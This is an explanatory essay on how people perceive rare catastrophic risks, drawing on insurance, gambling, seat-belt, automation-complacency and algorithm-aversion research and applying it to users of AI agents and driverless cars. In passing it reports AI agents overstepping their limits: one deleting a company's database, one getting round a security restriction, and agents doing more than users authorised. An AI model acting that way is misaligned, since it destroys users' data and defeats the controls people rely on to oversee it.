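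Some homeowners may not buy even a cheap policy because they doubt that the insurer will pay. *Natural hazard insurance demand*, a systematic review, cites research in which people's willingness to pay depended partly on whether the provider was a government, a charity or a private company. The review links this to trust. Distrust is a less plausible explanation for the bids of zero in the laboratory, where the researcher runs both the hazard and the insurance.

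Ignorance is harder to rule out as a reason why so few people insure against floods. The 1970s surveys found that many people did not know that flood insurance was available, what it covered or how likely a flood was. These people had no stated probability to reject. However, *Flood insurance is a driver of population growth in European floodplains*, a modelling paper, draws on evidence that people tend to overestimate the chance of a flood and underestimate the damage. Its model assumes that the average household thinks a flood is five times as likely as it really is and 80% as damaging. The household's expected loss is then four times the true figure, which should make insurance look like a bargain. If these assumptions are about right, mistaken beliefs about floods can't by themselves explain why so few people insure.

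People also change their minds after a flood. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a cycle in which people ignore a possible disaster, pay close attention once it has happened, and forget it again as years pass without another. A homeowner may buy insurance right after a flood and later drop it. Some people do the opposite because they wrongly believe that a flood is less likely just after one has occurred and becomes "due" as time passes. If the yearly risk remains 1%, someone relying on that number has no reason to do either. These homeowners seem to be responding to their experience, and Hertwig and Erev found in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (2009) that people tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience.

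The wide use of other kinds of insurance does not show that people weigh rare disasters carefully. In 1972 George Bernstein, then the federal insurance administrator, told a Senate subcommittee that most people had bought fire insurance only when their mortgage lenders required it. The flood programme eventually adopted a similar rule, requiring insurance for federally funded building in flood-prone areas.

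### Stating the risk per use or over a lifetime

If people ignore risks below a threshold, stating the same risk over a longer period should make some of them take notice. If each use has the same independent probability p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the tool that fails once in 10,000 tasks, used ten times a working day, this gives:

| Period | Tasks | Chance of at least one catastrophic failure |
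|---|---|---|
| One task | 1 | 0.01% |
| One day | 10 | 0.1% |
| One month (20 days) | 200 | 2% |
| One year (250 days) | 2,500 | 22% |
| Five years | 12,500 | 71% |

Somebody who ignores probabilities below 1% would ignore the risk if they thought about one task or one day at a time, but not if they thought about a month.

The 1978 seat-belt paper tested this idea on 79 people, most of them students. The single-trip group learned that about 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The lifetime group saw the same risks over 40,000 trips, roughly fifty years of travel, which came to about a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of a disabling injury. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often as a result, while only 10% of the single-trip group expected any change in their use. Support for compulsory seat belts or air bags was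 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the single-trip group.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Along with its numbers, each group read a short argument based on them. The lifetime group read that seat belts were "quite important", and the single-trip group read that they were "just not necessary". The experiment also recorded only what participants said they expected to do.

Chaudhry and colleagues provide stronger evidence from six high-stakes experiments in which participants had a financial reason to choose what they preferred. A 1% yearly chance of a flood is a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. Stating risks in this cumulative form made people more likely to pay for protection, and the effect did not fade when they chose repeatedly and saw the results. The size of the stated probability explained much of the change, but people responded less strongly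 to it when the period was longer.

Wording can change choices even when the risk is stated over the same period. In the 1985 paper, Slovic and colleagues describe a hypothetical vaccine that reduced a person's risk of disease from 20% to 10%. When they said it protected half of the people who took it, 40% of students said they would get vaccinated. When they said it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains, 57% did, although the overall risk was the same. People seem to prefer eliminating one danger to reducing a broader danger by the same amount.

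If people change their choice when only the wording changes, they cannot be following a settled judgement about the risk. This supports the view that buyers often misjudge rare failures. But the lifetime figure doesn't always lead to a better choice, because benefits also accumulate. Over a year, the user in the table still saves more than they lose on average, so someone who sees only the 22% may reject a tool that is worth using. Someone who sees only the 0.01% may not notice that they could not survive the loss.

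## How use without failure makes people less careful

In most of the insurance experiments, people saw the odds and then made a decision. Someone who uses a tool every day learns about the risk from the results instead, and when failures are rare, nearly every task goes well. People who learn about a rare risk this way tend to give it less weight than people who read the odds, a difference that psychologists call the description-experience gap. A buyer who was wary of a tool on the first day may therefore have stopped taking precautions by the end of the month, although the danger is the same.

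### Reading the odds and sampling them

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning in an experiment with 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Half of the students read a description of each choice, such as a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The other half saw only two unmarked buttons. Each click showed a random outcome from that button's option. Clicks were free, and students could make as many as they liked before choosing one option to play for money. Each student faced three of the six problems below, so each percentage reported for them comes from 25 people.

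| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Sure win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Sure win of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

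The problem most like a decision about a risky tool was the choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Twice as many students took the gamble after sampling as after reading the odds. When the rare outcome was a prize of 32 points, the students who had sampled were less likely to gamble on it, so a general taste for gambling doesn't explain the result. In all six problems, they chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to students who had read the odds, although the difference in the problem with two small prizes (4 points or 3) could be due to chance.

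Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap could lead doctors and patients to disagree about risks. For example, a parent reads that a vaccine causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000, while a doctor has vaccinated many children and seen no seizures. In Heesen's study, neurologists were more cautious about natalizumab than their patients were, which doesn't fit this pattern. But nearly all of those patients were taking the drug, so they too had experienced doses that did them no harm.

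*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, compared with 36 in the 2004 experiment. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certainty, and nearly disappeared when both options were gambles. A choice between an AI agent and an employee is a choice between two gambles, because employees also delete things by mistake. But a user who thinks of their own work as safe may be closer to the 20-point case.

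Real catastrophes are much rarer and more damaging than the losses in these experiments. The rarest outcome in the 2004 experiment was 250 times as likely as a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, and a loss of 32 points cost a student 64 cents. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap grew as the rare outcome became less likely, at least when one of the options was certain, which suggests that it would not disappear at lower probabilities. They found no sign that the gap depended on whether people were playing for money, but no experiment risked anything comparable to the loss of a company's database.

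### When people know the odds and also see the results

The students who clicked on buttons had never seen the odds, but a tool's buyer may have read a warning before using it, so it matters whether experience still changes behaviour when people know the odds. In an experiment that Erev describes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, people were told the odds and then chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 shekel and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. For the first five rounds they saw no results, and they chose the sure loss 51% of the time. After each later round, they saw what both options would have paid. Within about five rounds of this feedback they came to prefer the gamble, and they then chose it 65% of the time.

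The gamble costs 1 shekel on average, the same as the sure loss, so neither choice is a mistake. The change is fairly modest, from 49% to 65%. But people already knew the probability and size of the loss, so nothing they learned during those rounds should have changed their minds. Erev says most people come to behave as if they believe "it won't happen to me".

The odds explain why feedback has this effect. The chance of avoiding the 1 in 20 loss for five rounds in a row is 0.95^5, or 77%, and for 13 rounds it is still 51%. Most people who judge the gamble by a handful of recent results will therefore see that it cost them nothing, while the alternative always costs a shekel.

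When failures are rarer, this period of apparent safety can last for years. With the tool that fails once in 10,000 tasks, about 90% of users have seen no failure after 1,000 tasks. Half have still seen none after about 6,900 tasks, which takes nearly three years at ten tasks per working day. If users estimated the failure rate from their own first 1,000 tasks, most would wrongly put it at zero, and the few who had seen one failure would put it ten times too high.

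### How much a clean record should reassure a user

A user who doesn't know the failure rate has some reason to relax as the tool keeps working. Suppose a new user thinks it equally likely that the tool fails once in 10,000 tasks, in which case it is a bargain, or once in 1,000, in which case the $20,000 loss averages $20 per task and the tool is not worth using. A run of 1,000 tasks without a failure has a 90% chance of happening with the good tool and a 37% chance with the bad one. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, the chance that the user has the good tool rises from 50% to

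0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.37) = 71%

This is real evidence, but it isn't enough to justify using the tool. With a 29% chance that the tool is the bad one, the expected loss is still about $7.20 per task, more than the $5 saving. The user would need about 1,800 tasks without a failure, or more than eight months of use, before the expected loss fell below the saving.

It can be reasonable for people to grow more confident in a tool as they use it without failure, but a careful person would do so slowly, and not at all if they already had a failure rate they could trust. People in the experiments changed their behaviour within a few rounds even when they knew the exact odds, which is hard to explain as a sensible response to evidence.

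### Why experienced risks count for less

This happens partly because people often haven't seen the rare event. In the 2004 experiment, the typical student clicked only 15 times before choosing, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. Of the 25 who sampled the 10% chance of winning 32, 18 never saw the prize. Those 18 can hardly be said to have underweighted it, because as far as they knew, that button paid nothing. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error could explain the whole result, and that people treat the frequencies they have seen much as prospect theory predicts.

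Wulff and colleagues agree that small samples are the largest cause of the gap. In about a third of the cases they examined, people chose without seeing every possible outcome. But when they looked only at cases where the sample closely matched the true odds, they still found a gap in five out of six problems.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, removed sampling error by having students in Boston draw every ball from two boxes before choosing one to play for money. The students were told that each box held 100 balls, and most kept a tally with pencil and paper. One box offered a 10% or 20% chance of a large prize, and the other a likely but smaller prize. People discounted the rare prize even though they had seen it at its true frequency. Only 38% of the choices made after drawing the balls were for the rare prize, compared with 56% of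 those made after reading a description.

Barron and Ursino think people choose based on a few cases they happen to remember. Someone who has seen ten prizes among 100 balls may recall only the last half-dozen draws when choosing. The 2004 experiment gives some support to the idea that recent results count more. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. But of the 21 studies Wulff and colleagues counted, ten found that recent outcomes had more influence, nine found no such effect, and two found that early outcomes had more.

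Erev also reports that people were least cautious about three rounds after a loss and most cautious 11 to 16 rounds after. If they simply remembered the latest results, they would be most cautious right after a loss. Erev suggests that people look for past situations that resemble the present one and choose whatever worked best in those. Few past situations resemble the moments after a rare loss, so people again rely on a small number of cases. This strategy can work well when events follow a pattern, but it misleads people when failures are random. For example, if an option repeatedly loses 1 point three times and then wins 2, it makes sense to choose it after three losses, even though it loses on average.

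### Expecting a failure and taking the risk anyway

People can overestimate the chance of a rare failure and still take the risk, so correcting their beliefs may not make them more careful. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) describes an experiment in which 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, with feedback on both options. In the last 50 rounds, they also estimated the chance that the large loss would come next. Their average estimate was 27%, well above the true figure, but they took the gamble 80% of the time. If the chance had really been 27%, gambling would have lost them an average of 5.4 points each time, nearly twice the sure loss.

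The same thing happened when another group of students could choose a gamble with a 15% chance of winning 18 points. They also overestimated the chance of the rare outcome, yet chose the gamble less than a quarter of the time. This suggests that a liking for gambling with losses doesn't fully explain the first group's choices.

Barron and Yechiam also surveyed Israeli students after a period in which suicide bombings had occurred on 71 of 700 days. One group rated another attack as less likely on the day after a fatal attack than on the day after a quiet day. A separate group said they were more cautious on the day after a fatal attack. People seem to have based their caution on something other than their estimate of the danger, although these are recollections and the two groups answered different questions.

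In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) repeated the laboratory experiment with several hundred people. They found the same averages but interpreted individuals' behavior differently. About three-quarters of the participants seemed to think that the losses followed a pattern. Their estimates of the chance of a loss were low just after one and rose as time went by without another. 83% of participants gambled less often in rounds when they thought a loss was more likely.

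An invented example shows how someone can act on their beliefs and still appear to contradict themselves. The gamble breaks even at a 15% chance of losing 20 points. Suppose a player thinks the chance is 5% in eight rounds out of ten and 80% in the other two. Their average estimate is 20%, which is too high, but they still take the gamble in the eight rounds where they think the chance is 5%. Each of those choices agrees with what they believe at the time, but they are wrong to think they can tell when the loss is coming.

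Szollosi and colleagues' participants knew roughly how often losses happened. At the end, they estimated that they had seen about 15 losses on average, and the true number was 18. Paying people for accurate estimates brought their estimates closer to 15%, but in the largest experiment those people also gambled more often than people paid only for their choices. Correcting an exaggerated fear can lead people to take more risk, which may be a better decision if the new estimate is right.

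Both accounts cast doubt on surveys that ask people how much they worry about a product. A user may say that an agent will probably make a terrible mistake one day, yet still let it run unattended because the current task looks like many others that went well. Unlike the laboratory gamble, a real tool may fail more often on some kinds of task than on others, so it is reasonable for users to look for warning signs. But someone who has never seen a failure can't know whether they are looking for the right signs.

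### Seat belts and car radios

The average American made about 800 car trips a year in the late 1960s, nearly all of them without an accident. Slovic and colleagues argue that each safe trip rewards a driver for leaving the seat belt off, because the driver saves a little effort and nothing bad happens. A driver who buckles up puts up with some discomfort without seeing any benefit. About two-thirds of drivers never have a disabling injury, so most will never learn from experience why a seat belt matters.

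This argument explains why few people wore seat belts even though most knew that belts worked. But Slovic and colleagues did not follow drivers over time, so they did not test whether people learn to be careless. Some drivers may have decided against belts before their first trip.

In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a front panel they could detach to make it less attractive to thieves. Within two weeks, most had stopped detaching it. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) cites this finding, from a 2006 study by Yechiam and others, as an example of people learning to be complacent. Buyers had theft in mind when they chose the radio. Once they had the car, detaching the panel was a small nuisance at the end of every trip, and almost every time no thief came.

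Buyers may instead have judged the risk of theft correctly but not realised how tiresome the panel would be, in which case they might have been right to stop. Either way, paying for a safety feature does not show that a customer will use it. If a company buys an AI agent because it asks permission before deleting files, employees may soon approve every request without reading it.

Plonsky and colleagues tested whether people prefer whatever works best most of the time, even when given a full description of the odds. Groups of four played a repeated game in which a "reckless" option won 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points the other 2% of the time. A "responsible" option earned no points and was free of risk only if nobody in the group was reckless. Players chose the reckless option 91% of the time. This result alone shows little about how people weigh rare losses, because once one player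 was reckless, the responsible players faced the same 2% risk without the extra point, so they were better off being reckless too.

Plonsky and colleagues found clearer evidence in a second version, which added a third option. If, again, nobody was reckless, this option won 2 points 90% of the time and lost 19 points the other 10%. It was worse on average and riskier than the responsible option whatever the others did, but players chose it 62% of the time and the responsible option only 22%. They seem to have been drawn to it because it usually won 2 points.

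The same tendency can be used to promote safety. During the COVID-19 pandemic, use of a contact-tracing app among employees of one nursing home more than tripled when the app also began to save them a little time each day. Usage stayed high for at least four weeks, and nobody had to persuade the employees that infection was more likely than they thought.

### When a summary of past results makes things worse

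Showing users everyone's results might not make them more careful, even if they see too few failures of their own to learn from. *Super‐Underweighting of Rare Events with Repeated Descriptive Summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015) tested something similar in three experiments. People chose repeatedly from a set of safe and risky options, and some of them regularly received a summary of past outcomes. In all three experiments, those who received summaries took more risks, even though the summaries should have made the rare losses harder to miss.

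Yechiam and colleagues' explanation is that people respond to how often things happen. A summary of a rare hazard is mostly good news. Suppose a seller reports each month that its agent completed 99,990 out of 100,000 tasks without a serious failure. The report accurately gives users the failure rate they need, 1 in 10,000. But a user who reads it every month is mainly reminded that nearly everything went well.

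Chaudhry and colleagues found that people buy more protection when they see the risk of a flood over 30 years. This seems to conflict with the result above, but the 30-year figure is the chance that a flood will happen to the reader at least once, which is large enough to notice. A summary of past results shows disasters as a tiny fraction of the total. A seller could honestly publish either one, and they would probably have opposite effects on how careful its customers are.

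### Watching a machine that works

With many automated tools, people have to decide how closely to watch the tool as well as whether to take the risk of using it. Complacency here means checking a machine less when it has worked well so far.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some people, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system stayed constant were much worse at noticing the malfunctions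 it missed than people whose system kept changing.

The effect depended on how much else people had to do. When monitoring was their only task, they were very good at noticing failures, however reliable the system was. So people can watch a machine well, at least for the length of a laboratory session, but stop when other work needs their attention. This is a serious limitation, because people usually buy automation to free someone for other work.

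The main comparison was between steady and changing performance, so it doesn't directly show that people watch a better machine less closely than a worse one. There are good reasons to expect it, however. The better the machine, the more often a check finds nothing, and checking then becomes like wearing a seat belt, an effort with no visible reward. The benefit of a check also really does fall. If e is the rate at which the tool makes dangerous errors, d is the share of those errors that a check catches, and L is the loss from an error that gets through, a check is worth

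d × e × L

to a user who bears the whole loss. Suppose an uncaught error costs $20,000 and a check catches nine errors in ten. If the user's time is worth $50 an hour, a one-minute check costs 83 cents.

| Tool's dangerous errors | Value of a check | Worth one minute? | Failure rate with checks | Failure rate without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | $18.00 | Yes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
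| 1 in 5,000 tasks | $3.60 | Yes | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 tasks | $0.18 | No | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A user who stops checking the best of these tools is making a sensible decision. The time saved is worth more than the losses checking would prevent, and the user still has fewer disasters than someone who carefully checks the worst tool.

The middle tool is the most dangerous. Suppose a seller reduces its product's dangerous errors from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 5,000, and its customers respond by no longer checking its work. Checking used to catch nine in ten of these errors, so catastrophic failures rise from one in 10,000 tasks to one in 5,000. Customers suffer twice as many disasters with a tool that is five times more reliable. They would have been much better off if they had kept spending a minute checking each task.

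These customers are unlikely to learn from experience that they have made a mistake. After 1,000 unchecked tasks, 82% of the people using the middle tool will have had no disaster, compared with 99% of those using the best one. Someone who stops checking also stops seeing the errors that a check would have caught, which were the least harmful warning available.

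## Dread, control and the stricter standard people set for machines

Users tend to relax around a tool that has never failed them, but many people won't try such a tool in the first place. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that six in ten American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA in 2025 that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. So people don't treat every small risk as zero. Their reaction to a danger also depends on whether they chose it, whether they feel in control and how horrible the outcome would be. They sometimes forgive a person for a mistake that they would hold against a machine.

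### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with rough estimates of their benefits. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them.

A company that installs a coding agent has chosen the risk, but the customers whose records the agent can delete have not. If Starr was right, the company may accept a failure rate that would outrage its customers. Robotaxis divide people similarly, because pedestrians face the danger without booking a ride. This may be one reason people can support a technology and still want tighter rules for it. *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards* (Ardary, 2026) reports that Texans also want more accountability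 from the companies that put the vehicles on the road.

Starr assumed that people know and accept the risks they live with, which may not be true of skiers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) instead asked people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They also scored each one on nine qualities, such as how new it was, how much control people had over it and whether it could kill many people at once.

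Hazards that scored high on one quality often scored high on several others. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a larger study of 81 hazards, in which two combined scores captured much of the difference between hazards. "Dread" combined a lack of control with deadly and possibly catastrophic consequences. "Unknown" combined newness with harm that people can't observe or that appears only later. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted the government to restrict it. Experts' risk ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

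Ordinary cars kill many people but cause little dread, because driving is familiar and drivers feel in control. A driverless car is unfamiliar and takes away that control. An AI agent is also new, but it seldom threatens anyone's life, so people may fear it less than a driverless car even if it fails more often. *Risk Within Reason* argues that society often gives too much weight to the risks of new technologies, which are hard to estimate, and does too little about voluntary risks such as driving and diet.

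These ratings don't show which quality matters most. People usually know the risks they choose and feel able to control them, so choice itself may explain little of Starr's 1,000-fold difference.

### Why a useful product seems safer

People can judge a technology's risks and benefits from a general feeling that it is good or bad, a habit called the affect heuristic. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) told people about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power without mentioning the risks. People who read that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of the risk. Telling people that the risk was low also tended to raise their estimate of the benefit.

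The break-even rule for using a tool needs separate estimates of its benefit and its failure rate. A customer who likes the tool may overestimate the benefit and underestimate the failure rate. The natalizumab patients in Heesen's study may be an example, since they overestimated the drug's benefit and rated their own risk below that of other patients. An advertisement that makes people like a product could therefore make it seem safer without mentioning safety.

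### Why disasters come to mind so easily

Fear of unlikely disasters may also result from a sensible way of thinking under time pressure. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, assume that people decide by imagining a few possible outcomes. Suppose riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one in a million chance of disaster. Someone who imagined outcomes as often as they really occur would need to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster once. They would almost always take the risk, even if the disaster was bad enough to make the ride a terrible choice on average.

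Lieder and colleagues show that someone who can imagine only a few outcomes does better to think of extreme ones more often than they occur, and then to give them less weight to make up for it. The best chance of imagining an outcome is proportional to

p × |u − average|

where p is the outcome's probability, u is its value, and the average is the expected value of the choice.

The tool that saves $5 per task and destroys $20,000 once in 10,000 tasks has an average gain of $3 per task. An ordinary task is almost certain and is $2 better than the average, so the formula gives about 2. The disaster is about $20,000 worse than the average but has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which also gives about 2. The user should therefore imagine the disaster about half the time.

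A user who imagines only two outcomes has a 50% chance of imagining one disaster and one ordinary task. In that case, they correct for how often they imagine disasters and reach the right answer, a gain of $3. They also have a 25% chance of imagining two ordinary tasks and seeing no danger, and a 25% chance of imagining two disasters and refusing a good tool. The calculation is only an illustration, but the pattern resembles the results of the insurance experiments in which some people bid nothing and others bid far too much.

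The theory can be reconciled with the finding that people underweight rare events they learn about from experience, because Lieder and colleagues assume that people draw on memories and that more extreme events leave stronger ones. Someone who has used an agent for a year without a disaster has none of their own to remember. A non-user who has read about the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds has a vivid memory of a failure but no memories of uneventful tasks.

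### Losing confidence after a machine's mistake

For *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments on whether people trust a statistical model after seeing its mistakes. In one, 361 people used application details to predict how well real business students had done. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results, another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

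The model was the better choice. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the task with the business students, and 90–97% larger when ranking US states by number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, and in most of the experiments this included those who had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the group that had seen no results and 2.49 in the group that had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

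Overconfidence in their own ability doesn't fully explain this, because people also turned away from the model when the alternative was another person's forecasts. Some loss of confidence was justified, however. In the largest experiment, people estimated how many of the 50 states the model and they themselves would rank exactly right:

| | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before seeing any results | 30.4 | 16.7 |
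| Estimate after seeing that forecaster's results | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| Actual performance | 6.0 | 2.2 |

People started out far too optimistic about both the model and themselves, and became more realistic. But they were wrong to abandon the model, which was the better forecaster. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had.

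More recent work suggests that the type of mistake matters more than who makes it. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, compared obvious errors with errors that were just as wrong but harder to spot. Obvious errors put people off more, whether a predictive model or a large language model made them. People also avoided another person who made the same obvious mistake, so they were not simply holding machines to a stricter standard. A deleted database is a very obvious mistake, but few users ever see one.

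### A little control makes people more willing

People are much more likely to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale of 1 to 100. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose them over their own. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose the model's forecasts.

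In a later experiment, people were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. When they could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 68% when they could adjust them by 2 points and 71% when they could adjust them by 10. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit of control when 280 people predicted bicycle rentals. Showing people how the model reached its forecasts had no significant effect on whether they chose it.

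In these experiments, a little control helped people because it led them to use a model that performed better than they did. It could also harm people by leading them to use a tool whose risks outweigh its benefits. A customer who would refuse a fully automatic agent may accept one with an approval button, even if the button prevents very few disasters.

People want this kind of control over AI agents. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks in work and daily life. Many wanted an agent to do much of a task while they kept the final say. They were more willing to delegate travel and communication than matters of physical or mental health. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, trust depended on the task and appeared to fall most when an action was irreversible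 and visible to other people. Students also regretted delegating when the agent did more than they had authorised, even if its output was correct.

### When people prefer the machine

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They point out that the 2015 paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes, though researchers have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general.

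Two recent reviews pooled hundreds of results to find out when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. *AI aversion or appreciation? (2025)* covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants and measures preferences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People preferred AI by 0.27 when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI for sales forecasts but not for skin-cancer diagnosis, even though AI has done at least as well as humans at it.

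Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an average preference against AI of 0.21 across two decades of experiments. This preference had shrunk almost to zero in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. Reactions were more negative in transport and public safety, so people may keep resisting driverless cars after they accept AI for office work.

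### How much safer a driverless car must be

Surveys suggest that many people would reject a driverless car that was only slightly safer than a human driver. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for people to tolerate them equally. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than current traffic risk.

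This standard could lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year in a country, and driverless cars would kill half as many on the same journeys. If the country waited until the cars were four times as safe as human drivers, 20,000 more people would die each year it waited than if everyone had switched at once.

An individual driver may still have good reason to demand more than average safety. The average includes drunk and reckless drivers, and someone with half the average crash risk would need a car twice as safe as the average driver to match their own safety. However, *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) found that people tend to think they drive better than average, and that this belief contributes to their extreme safety demands. A person may also doubt the manufacturer's figures, which would justify a safety margin until independent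 evidence is available.

### Why fear can persist while users grow confident

Few people have ridden in a driverless car, so public surveys mainly measure the opinions of people who haven't. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless ride service, and that most doubted its safety. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that the British were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

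People who don't use a tool can change their minds about it because of the news. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that the share of drivers too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The timing doesn't prove the crash caused the increase, but almost none of these drivers could have become afraid by riding in such a car.

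Fear has fallen since then, though not steadily. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) puts it at 61% in January 2025, down from 66% a year earlier. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) suggests that Americans may still be warming to the technology.

A national average says little about users when there are so few of them. In this invented example, users become less afraid while the public as a whole becomes more afraid:

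| | Share of people | Afraid in year one | Afraid in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Non-users | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Everyone | 100% | 58% | 62% |

Users may also be less afraid than non-users because unafraid people are more likely to become users. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people are afraid of robotaxis, and 50 of the other 400 start riding in them. None of the riders is afraid, compared with 63% of the 950 non-riders, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey that compares users with non-users at one point in time can't distinguish this selection effect from learning.

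In an older AAA survey reported in Automotive Fleet, drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely to trust the technology than drivers without them. AAA suggested that gradual experience can ease people's fears, but people who already trusted the technology may have been more likely to buy those cars. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had used AI for a task wanted more automation of it, and either explanation could apply there too.

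A survey repeated every year can't show whether individuals grew more confident unless it follows the same people. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers increasingly preferred assistive technology such as Level 2 systems but became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars. The results would look like this if people came to trust the systems they used and continued to fear the others. But the study kept only one response per household, so it can't show whether any individual changed in this way. It also covered only drivers who had some familiarity with automation, a group that may have come to include more cautious people as the technology spread.

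Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two effects in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They showed 73 experienced users of AI agents descriptions of failures, such as an agent getting round a security restriction. Users who had experienced a type of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than users who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. The analysis allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others and for some failures being worse than others. But nearly all the participants were frequent users, so the study would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a bad failure.

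Experiments that randomly assign who gets experience rule out selection, because the groups start out alike. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments show that seeing a model perform can make people less willing to use it. In Hertwig and Erev's experiments, by contrast, people who experienced a gamble's results became more willing to risk a rare loss. These findings are compatible because the participants saw failures at different rates. The model's forecasts of business students' performance were off by about 23 points out of 100 on average, so people saw repeated errors, whereas the gamblers seldom saw a loss.

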